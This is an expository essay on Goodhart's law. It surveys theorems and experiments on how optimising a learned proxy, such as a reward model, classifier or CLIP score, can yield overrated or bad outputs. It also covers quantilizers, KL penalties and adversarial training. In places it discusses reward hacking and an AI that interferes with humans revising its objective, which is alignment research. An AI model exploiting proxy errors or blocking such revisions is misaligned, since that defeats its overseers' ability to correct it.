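If one item in a million is bad, the chance of getting at least one bad item in n draws is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 0.1% for 1,000 draws and 63% for a million. A tester who inspected a million samples would still have a 37% chance of finding no bad items. Sampling offers no protection if the stakes are high enough, because an AI that made a million important decisions by sampling would have the same 63% chance of making at least one bad decision.

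A search that keeps the best of many draws will discard the bad item if its score is low, so the result is safer than an ordinary sample. If the item is so overrated that it outscores everything else, the search returns it whenever it is drawn. A million samples then contain, on average, one bad face and 999,999 good ones, but the highest-scoring face among them has a 63% chance of being bad.

### From sampling to maximizing by degrees

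A single formula covers the range between the two. Give each item a weight of

base frequency × exp(score / β),

and draw items in proportion to their weights. When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every item and the result is ordinary sampling. As β approaches zero, the highest score takes over. A smaller β therefore means more optimization pressure.

Developers of language models aim for roughly this distribution when they train a model against a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe it, the training tries to maximize the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

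D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q is the base distribution and P the new one. The distribution with the best balance of score and penalty is the weighted one above.

Suppose one item in a million is overrated and scores 10, while every ordinary item scores 1.

| β | Share of outputs that are the overrated item |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% |

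The change is sudden because the item's rarity is fixed while its advantage grows exponentially with 1/β. The item starts at odds of a million to one against, and the weighting multiplies those odds by exp(9/β). This multiplier is 90 at β = 2 and about 8,100 at β = 1, both far below a million, but it is 66 million at β = 0.5. The penalty also gives the turning point. Switching entirely to the overrated item gains 9 points and incurs a penalty of β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β, so switching gives a net gain once β is below about 0.65.

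A developer who lowered β in steps would get little warning from the score. At β = 1 the average score has risen only from 1 to 1.07. The developer would probably find the bad item by inspecting a few hundred outputs at β = 1, but would need to inspect many thousands at β = 2.

The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because its ordinary items are all equally good and pressure cannot select better ones among them. In a realistic base distribution, some ordinary items are better than others, and moderate pressure would favour those first.

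### Extremal Goodhart

One freak item is not enough to support *value fragility*, because the claim is supposed to hold for slightly wrong values in general. The closest thing to a formal argument for it that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts extremal Goodhart with regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone probably won't get the best player, but will tend to get better players than by picking at random. In extremal Goodhart, the search goes outside the range where the correlation held. For example, someone whose extraordinary height came from an illness might hardly be able to run.

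Regressional Goodhart is fairly easy to correct for, because a coach who picks players by height can estimate how much height matters and discount accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because data from the ordinary range may not show that the relationship between height and ability changes at the extremes.

Extremal Goodhart may prove too much as a general argument. Carlsmith points out that it applies however slightly two sets of values differ, so it would make most people's ideal futures worthless to one another. Anyone who doubts that conclusion needs a reason why the argument fails for humans, and the reason might also apply to some AIs.

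### When large errors are rare enough

Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of an item's true value and an error, and work out what happens to true value when a search keeps only items with very high scores. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed in this sense, while the bell curve is light-tailed.

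Suppose an item's value and error add up to a score of 100. If value and error follow bell curves of equal width, the most likely split is 50 points each, because two fairly extreme events together are more likely than one event twice as extreme. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, the item most likely has an ordinary value and an error of nearly 100.

Kwa and colleagues proved both patterns for errors that are independent of true value. When the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected items grows without limit as the threshold rises. When the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to that of the base distribution, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

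The name overstates the result. A search that fails in this way does only as well as sampling, so with a face generator it would return an ordinary face. The sheet of repeated eyes and mouths is much worse than an ordinary sample, and a search would return it only if the largest errors fell on bad items, which independence rules out. The extremal Goodhart argument has a more pessimistic conclusion because it compares the result with a random point among all possibilities, which for images would be coloured static.

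A KL penalty can also fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion. A system that produces such an error in 1% of its outputs raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million in one output per 100,000, the gain is still at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. With a light tail of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in either case. Kwa and colleagues do not think training would necessarily find such a system, and they note that a light-tailed or bounded score prevents the problem. Any score over a finite set of images or texts is bounded, so the theorems are approximations that hold over the range a search can reach.

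### When errors depend on value

Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and give an example of what can happen without it. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Items within one point of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get a perfectly accurate score. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But nearly all of the very high scores belong to ordinary items with lucky errors, so stricter selection never pushes the average true value above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because selection favours the top of the ordinary range, but the lesson is the same.)

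Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out the case where value and error both follow bell curves and may be correlated. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the selected items is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value, so light tails alone do not make a proxy safe.

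*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. It proves that the tail of the error determines which applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sums up such results by saying that the problem worsens steadily as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

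Majka and El-Mhamdi found an exception. In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low true values. The average true value is 1 before selection and falls toward zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 for one of their distributions and 0.00000001 for another with a lighter tail. How errors relate to true value can therefore matter more than how large they get.

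### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky's minds without boredom or consciousness lack a whole component of value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this kind of mistake. In their model the world has several attributes that a person cares about, and an AI's proxy depends on only some of them. The theorem needs these conditions:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any included attribute raises the proxy.
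- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes the person worse off than any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough. This can happen without the AI being hostile to the omitted attributes, because as long as one of them is above its minimum, the AI can reduce it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes.

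Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is serious, but arbitrarily bad results require attributes that can fall much further.

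The same model partly supports Grace's view that a learned value would contain every component with small errors. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives them weights of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 when they should be equal. Optimizing this proxy yields a total of 19.95, which is 0.25% below the maximum.

That reassuring figure depends on the curved resource limit, under which each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. Suppose instead that the four attributes share 20 units of a resource one for one, and that the value of each is the square root of its amount. The best division is again 5 each. Maximizing a proxy with the same slightly wrong weights, but without the square roots, puts all 20 units into one attribute and yields exactly half the best possible value. The proxy includes all four attributes but omits the fact that each additional unit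 of an attribute adds less value, much as Yudkowsky's mind without boredom does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied the case where people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the AI may waste resources in the worst possible way, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. If it reduces omitted attributes only to improve included ones, people can keep gaining by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most to them. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy and does not interfere with the revisions. Grace's 2019 post suggested that gradual correction might keep an imperfect AI in line, and these are conditions under which it does.

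### How much a proxy would have to contain

A theorem from 2026 concerns the amount of information a designer must supply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy for the value of outcomes. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a safety threshold, which is no higher than the value people could expect if the agent acted without knowing anything about its environment or their preferences. An untrained robot merely falls over, so the danger comes from competence. For the agent to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

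(1 / p) × D(s‖r)

bits of information about true value. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. The threshold is s, and r is slightly above the value an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary score. D(s‖r) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and r.

The first factor reflects the need for alternatives, since any particular outcome is probably out of the agent's reach. The second grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. If s is 0.5, r is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions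 of them. The theorem alone does not establish those figures.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption a network could not learn faces either, because it could infer nothing about the next face from 70,000 photographs. Grace's evidence is that networks do generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, where a network generalizes perfectly within each group and not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would remain enormous, since whole groups may be as hard to reach as single outcomes. The bound does not apply if a network can generalize from one group to another.

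Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. It applies the exp(score/β) weighting described above to an agent's policies. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem proves that such a combination exists but does not provide a way to find it.

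### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting the search in a way that provides a guarantee. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and then chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. The average harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times the average harm from the base distribution, and in general the limit is 1/q times. Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same limit. Keeping the best of n draws has a similar guarantee, because it makes no action more than n times as likely.

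The limit holds no matter how overrated an action is. In the example with one bad item in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it 0.01% of the time, whether its score is 10 or 10 billion. The exponential weighting lacks this property. At β = 2, raising the item's score from 10 to 20 increases the chance of picking it from 0.01% to 1.3%.

A quantilizer may also be less likely to build a maximizer than other agents designed to settle for a good enough result. Those agents might decide that building a maximizer is the surest way to get such a result. A quantilizer would rarely build one if people rarely do.

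The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limits multiply across steps, so an agent that takes the top tenth at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence of actions 10²⁰ times as common as in the base distribution. Quantilizers also do badly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

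Quantilizers are also weak when the task requires something rare. If a person would think of the right medical treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the usual harm. If overrated plans turn up once in a million attempts, such a quantilizer will always choose one. The people who argued in 2022 about whether a useful AI could stay near ordinary examples disagreed about how often tasks require something rare.

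### The shape of real errors

These theorems don't show how common overrated inputs are in a real network, how overrated they are, or whether they are bad. Kwa and colleagues began to investigate this by measuring the scores of two language reward models. One reward model's scores roughly followed a bell curve on text from a chat model, but it was unclear whether they did on random text. The other's scores roughly followed a bell curve on random text.

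They also searched for text that would maximize the first reward model's score. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. This text was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13. This is weak evidence that the errors are light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed score would allow a much larger gain for the same divergence.

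If the errors were also independent of true quality, more optimization should keep helping. But in measurements of small reward models, true quality eventually falls as optimization increases. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, perhaps because text with a large error also tends to have features people dislike. Better searches might also find heavier tails, since theirs covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Their largest random sample contained 30,000 texts, and a sample of that size has a 97% chance of missing an overrated text that occurs once in a million.

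## Experiments that search for the highest-scoring image

Soares predicted that the image a trained system scored as most face-like would not look human. Researchers have searched for such images since at least 2009, mostly to find out what their networks had learned. Their results support the prediction for ordinary classifiers when the search can change every pixel freely, but contradict it for some specially trained classifiers, whose highest-scoring images look like their category. Nearly all of this work concerns animals and objects, though one early experiment used faces.

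### How activation maximization works

In training, a program adjusts a network's parameters to suit the images. Activation maximization keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts a single image to raise the response of a chosen unit or score:

1. Start with an image, such as plain grey, random noise or a photograph.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the score. For every number in the image, the gradient gives how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly.
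3. Change all the numbers at once: new image = old image + step size × gradient.
4. Apply any constraint, for example by pulling the image back if it has moved too far from the start.
5. Repeat from step 2, for anything from dozens to thousands of rounds.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a classifier that had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. They looked for the image I that maximizes

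S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the category's score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of the image's numbers, and λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The search started from an image of zeros. They maximized the raw score and not the probability that the network computes from all 1,000 raw scores, because a search can raise one category's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. The results were understandable, but each tended to mix several aspects of the category in one picture.

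The procedure stops at a nearby peak in the score and does not find the highest-scoring image of all, so its result does not prove whether that image is strange or normal. But a meaningless image with a nearly perfect score does prove that a high score does not guarantee a good example, which is a problem for any agent that chooses by the score.

Following the gradient is so effective because an image contains so many numbers. A hypothetical scorer might multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then add up the results. Changing every number by 8/255 of the brightness range is barely visible to people. If the directions of these changes are random, the score typically moves by about 0.12. If each change follows the sign of its weight, the score rises by about 47. A tester who added random noise would conclude that the scorer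 was very stable, even though a search could easily exploit it.

### A unit that detects faces

The experiment closest to Soares's wording contradicted the prediction. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on single, unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from a compact internal description. They then tested every unit on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. The best unit separated faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "not a face" every time.

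They next searched for the image that this unit responded to most strongly, among all images whose squared pixel values add up to 1. The result resembles a face. Le and colleagues took this to confirm that the unit had learned the concept of a face, though they noted that such a search can get stuck on a local peak.

This is only one image from one unit, and the unit was a mediocre face detector. Still, it counts against the view that a maximized image must look wrong. It also suggests that a classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good an image a search will find, because far more accurate classifiers later produced much worse images.

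### Near-certain scores for unrecognisable images

The best-known evidence for Soares's view is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. It keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each category, picks one at random and alters it. The altered image then replaces the stored one in any category where it scores higher.

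The search built images either by altering pixels individually or by evolving a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which favours symmetry and repetition. Such formulas can produce recognisable pictures, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown by breeding them from the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues tried both methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier.

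| Network | How the search built images | Generations | Median probability for the intended category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | By formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | By formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel-by-pixel images look like television static. For ImageNet they mostly failed to get high scores, but in 45 categories the search found static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The images built by formula look like abstract designs with a few details typical of the category. The "starfish" has orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image only needs features that distinguish its category from the others, not everything a typical member has. A face classifier that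 ignored noses would have the same weakness.

Many of the designs repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the score often fell a little. They point out that fox ears recur across one of Simonyan and colleagues' images in the same way. A classifier that had learned the overall structure of a fox should lower its score for a picture with many pairs of ears. Real networks thus give high scores to something like the invented sheet of repeated eyes and mouths.

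A gradient search also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network scored at 99.99%. Many of the evolved images also fooled networks that were not used in the search. Evolution still found images scoring at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories when the score was an average across three networks with different designs.

Some evolved images do resemble their category, such as the chain-link fence, the computer keyboard and the strawberry. A university art museum accepted a selection for display. Dogs and cats were unusually hard to fake. ImageNet has many breeds of them, so the network may have learned them better, or the search may have struggled to find an image that scored high for one breed and low for similar ones.

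### Constraints that make images legible

Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced the method now known as DeepDream in *Inceptionism* (2015). They report that starting from noise and adjusting the image to raise a neural network's score for "banana" does not work very well by itself. It does work if the image must also have statistics like those of natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

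The clearer images exposed another kind of mistake, which noise would have hidden. One network's images of dumbbells all included a muscular arm, perhaps because none of its training photographs showed a dumbbell without one. A legible image can therefore still be wrong, and a person has to know what a dumbbell looks like to notice the error.

DeepDream's pictures of clouds full of animals are weaker evidence about Soares's claim because the program doesn't search for the best example of any one category. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes a detailed bird. The pictures therefore show what that layer responds to.

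Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give the fullest account of how to get a clear image. They found that a search without constraints produces an image "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns". What the unit detects tends to appear if the search runs long enough, but the patterns still dominate. They attribute part of the problem to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

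Their remedies range from mild to severe. A program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, although this also removes real edges. It can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. It can also confine the search to the outputs of a generator, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear how much of the realism comes from the generator. The most severe remedy is to pick the highest-scoring real photograph. Olah and colleagues mostly used small random shifts, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

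### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

All these remedies act on the search. Adversarial training changes the classifier instead. Ordinary training picks parameters that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training picks parameters that make small the average of

the largest error on x + δ, over every change δ of size at most ε,

where x is a training image. In practice, the program runs a short search before each update to find a small change that makes the classifier do badly, and then trains on the changed image with its original label. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

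Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained an ImageNet classifier this way with ε = 3. To make a picture of a category, they started from a random blur with that category's typical colours and raised the category's score for 60 steps, letting the image move up to a distance of 40 from the blur. They used no penalty for noise and no generator. Their randomly selected samples look like photographs of the intended things, but are less polished than a good generator's.

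The maximized images did better than BigGAN, then a leading generator, on one standard measure of sample quality and much worse on another. The Inception Score runs images through a separate classifier and is higher when the classifier's answers are confident and varied. The maximized images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The maximized images scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one behind the Inception Score. If so, their higher Inception Score is a small case of Goodhart's law.

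The classifier behind these pictures is 45% accurate on ImageNet. AlexNet, whose highest-scoring images were static and abstract designs, is about 57% accurate. Searching for the highest-scoring image gave much better results with the less accurate classifier, as one would expect if average accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of that image.

Another of their experiments tests Soares's prediction more severely. They started from photographs and ran a 500-step search for images that scored highest on a classifier for nine groups of animals, with a distance limit of 300. The greatest possible distance between two images of that size is about 388, so the limit left most of the space open. The results still resemble the target animals. The classifier had been trained on changes of at most 3.5, so it continued to work well at distances more than eighty times larger than those in its training.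 This is a counterexample to the view that the highest-scoring input must be a bad example, at least for searches of this strength.

But adversarial training does not remove every mistake. Santurkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, using a version of the method that limits the change to each pixel. The classifier seems to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and raising the horse score of a zebra picture did not turn the zebra into a horse. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task and expect richer data to help. Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore features that a small change can flip, but adding or removing a blue sky takes a large change, so the classifier can still rely on it.

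### Ironing out the squiggles

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) bases an argument about AI values on results like these. Davis grants Grace's point about image generators and agrees that failure from leaving one thing out now seems less likely. Davis still sees a danger that a learned score will fail under an enormous search, and therefore considers how robust machine learning can be made potentially a key question about the future.

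Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had disagreed about this in 2018. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to have "weird squiggles", special inputs that they label incorrectly, and did not expect anyone to remove them before powerful AI arrived. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

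Davis thinks that later evidence favours Christiano somewhat. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a digit classifier adversarially and then searched for changes that would fool it. When the search was allowed to make large enough changes, they became meaningful to people, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that the digit looks like a 4 or a 7.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested people as well as classifiers. They trained classifiers to resist image changes of size up to 10, then searched for changes of size up to 30 that would alter the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so even a change of 30 is fairly modest. People largely shared the classifiers' remaining weaknesses. When they viewed the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, they changed their answers too, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect on them.

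Whether squiggles can be removed depends partly on where they come from, and Davis reports evidence for two explanations. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a classifier gave the wrong answer, then trained a new network on them with the wrong answers as labels. For example, a picture of a bird with invisible changes might be labelled "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the categories. On this explanation, the first classifier had learned to use that information.

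Justin Gilmer and colleagues found simple inaccuracy in a much cleaner setting. They trained a network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger one. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points, so someone testing it by sampling would have had no reason to suspect a flaw. But its boundary was wrong along most directions, and a search could still find points on the spheres that it misclassified.

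One commenter on Davis's essay thought that adversarial training only treats symptoms, and doubted that it could be applied to values. The method needs a rule for which changes to train against and a source of correct labels. Both are easy to supply for photographs, because a photo of a cat still shows a cat after barely visible changes. But a superintelligent AI rearranging the world is not limited to small changes, and there is no accepted way to measure the distance between situations so that nearby ones are equally good. People would have to label strange situations themselves, which is slow, and their judgements may have weak points too.

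The objection about labels seems essentially right to me, and experiments with images don't answer it. The objection about small changes is less decisive, because the animal classifier behaved well on changes far larger than those it had trained on.

### Legible images from a classifier that still breaks

A search that ends in a sensible-looking image can seem to show that the classifier has learned the right concept. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples typically look meaningful to people will also be hard to fool. They built a classifier that processes each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts. Several of its layers vote on the answer, under a rule that stops one overconfident layer from deciding it. They described the aim as an "anti-Goodhart ensemble".

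Maximizing a category's score on this classifier gives images with recognisable features of the category. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the classifier kept about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the voting rule and the randomness had mostly been hiding the gradient from the attacker. They replaced the voting rule with a plain average, averaged the gradient over many random runs, and tested the resulting pictures on the original classifier. In their tests, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

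Those figures are corrected. The first version of the attack had an error that allowed changes much larger than the agreed limit, as Fort (2025) pointed out in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort added that attacks within the limit often make changes that people find meaningful. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is true of some of their pictures, such as a cat altered toward a dog, but not of others. They conclude that although robust classifiers often produce legible images, a classifier that produces them may not be robust. The same caution applies to Santurkar and colleagues' images of animals.

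### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, then applied the idea of using several resolutions to the search and left the scorer unchanged. The scorer was CLIP, a family of networks that score how well an image matches a caption. CLIP models were not trained to make images, and a plain search for a high score gives noise.

The method writes the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusts all the layers together. Each step averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise. Given a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland, the method produces a recognisable eruption after only 100 steps, and repeated runs produce different eruptions.

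The same kind of scorer can produce meaningless patterns or a natural-looking volcano, depending on how one searches. In a comparison, adjusting pixels directly gives noise-like patterns. Adding the extra models and altered copies gives some structure but no coherent picture, and then adding the layers gives a natural-looking image.

CLIP's score also rises when a picture contains its caption as text, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted part of the score for the caption "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same for "multiple exposure", to stop several pictures from being overlaid in one image. These flaws are not noise, and the designers could correct them because they could see them in the results. Quality also varied between runs, and some CLIP models made poor generators for no obvious reason.

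### Repairing the concept or restricting the search

The layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis change which images the search reaches first, but they do not fix CLIP's concept of a volcano. The finest layer can represent any picture by itself, so the method rules out no image. The noise-like images still score highly, and a different search could find them. Olah and colleagues used a similar technique, which makes coarse patterns as easy to change as fine ones. They note that it does not move the peaks in the score, and they could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or leads it to different peaks.

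Random shifts and added noise help more because they replace the score with an average over altered copies of the image, which penalizes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. The averaged score would be a somewhat better goal for an agent than the original. But averaging only removes errors that the alterations disrupt, so an arm attached to a dumbbell remains when the picture is shifted a few pixels.

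Retraining a network on fooling images can make it harder to fool, but does not always. Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images in an extra category and trained new networks to recognise them. For digits, 15 rounds did not help, although fooling images eventually made up a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet, one round cut the median probability that newly evolved images could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%.

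In another test, they gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling category. It had apparently learned what pictures made by formula look like, whether or not they show anything recognisable, so its resistance may not extend to images built in some other way.

Adversarial training provides the strongest evidence of a repaired concept, because a nearly unrestricted search with no rules about appearance finds images that look right. The evidence would be stronger if many different searches, including some designed to get around the training, all gave good results.

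Image researchers also know a great deal about what photographs have in common, so they can write useful constraints, and they can tell at a glance whether a constraint has worked. Someone designing a score for plans or futures would lack these advantages. Fernandez and Erdil doubted that people could judge states of the world nearly as well as images. Without that ability, a designer might stop refining the score while its highest-scoring result still had an error like the arm attached to the dumbbell.

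### The untested face discriminator

No one appears to have published either of the face discriminator experiments suggested in the 2022 thread. One would search all images for the one that gives the highest output. The other would stop updating the discriminator but continue training the generator, which a commenter predicted would lead to strange, nonhuman images. Le and colleagues' work on a face unit remains the closest to a direct test.

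Training a generator against a frozen discriminator is a form of activation maximization that adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels. The safer prediction is that the generator's images will lose variety, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned, because when the scoring is fixed, the generator does best by always making the highest-scoring image.

It is less certain that the faces would become strange. A discriminator gives higher scores to whatever the generator makes too rarely, so further training might first improve the generator by leading it to produce kinds of real faces it had neglected. After that, the generator would move toward images unlike any in the discriminator's training data, where ordinary classifiers give high scores to nonsense. However, StyleGAN builds its images from coarse to fine, which may steer it away from noise much as the layers do in Direct Ascent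 Synthesis. The faces could become nearly identical long before they stopped looking human.

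## Experiments that push a generator toward a higher score

Most developers of image generators apply some push toward images that look more typical, match the request better or please people more. They seldom rely on plain sampling, and they almost never let a search run without limits. A small push usually improves the images. With a stronger push, the score keeps rising, but the images lose variety and eventually get worse.

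### The face at the zero latent

The all-zero latent that cfoster0 proposed in 2022 is very unusual, though StyleGAN2-ADA turns it into a normal face. Each of a latent's 512 numbers has a standard deviation of 1, so the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which is highest at r = 0. r² is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so a typical latent lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the origin, and nearly all lie between 20 and 25. The density at the origin is about 10¹¹¹ times the density at a typical latent, but the chance that a random latent falls even within 10 of the origin is less than one in 10⁹⁰, because the space has far more volume farther out.

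StyleGAN2-ADA also rescales every latent to the same length before using it, so the face depends only on the latent's direction. The latent's density depends only on its length and is therefore unrelated to the face. A latent of all zeros has no direction, which makes it unlike any input the network processed in training. The generator still turns it into a face, which is mildly encouraging but does not test Soares's prediction.

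### The densest images

The densest images, as opposed to the densest latents, are poor. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for them by having a diffusion model remove noise in the ordinary way down to a chosen level, then finish without adding fresh noise, which leads to denser images. The method finds the densest result exactly only when the data follow a bell curve. In a test on small pictures, though, it always gave a denser image than any of 512 ordinary samples continued from the same point.

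The result depends on when the program stops adding noise. If it stops early, while the image is still mostly noise, the result tends to be blank. Stopping in the middle gives something like a cartoon, even though none of the training collections contained cartoons. Stopping late gives a blurred photograph.

One of the models was trained on the same Flickr portraits as StyleGAN. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test portraits to six degrees, and the model always assigned a higher density to the blurrier versions. They also compressed each image to estimate how much information it contained, and found a 97% correlation between that estimate and the model's density estimate.

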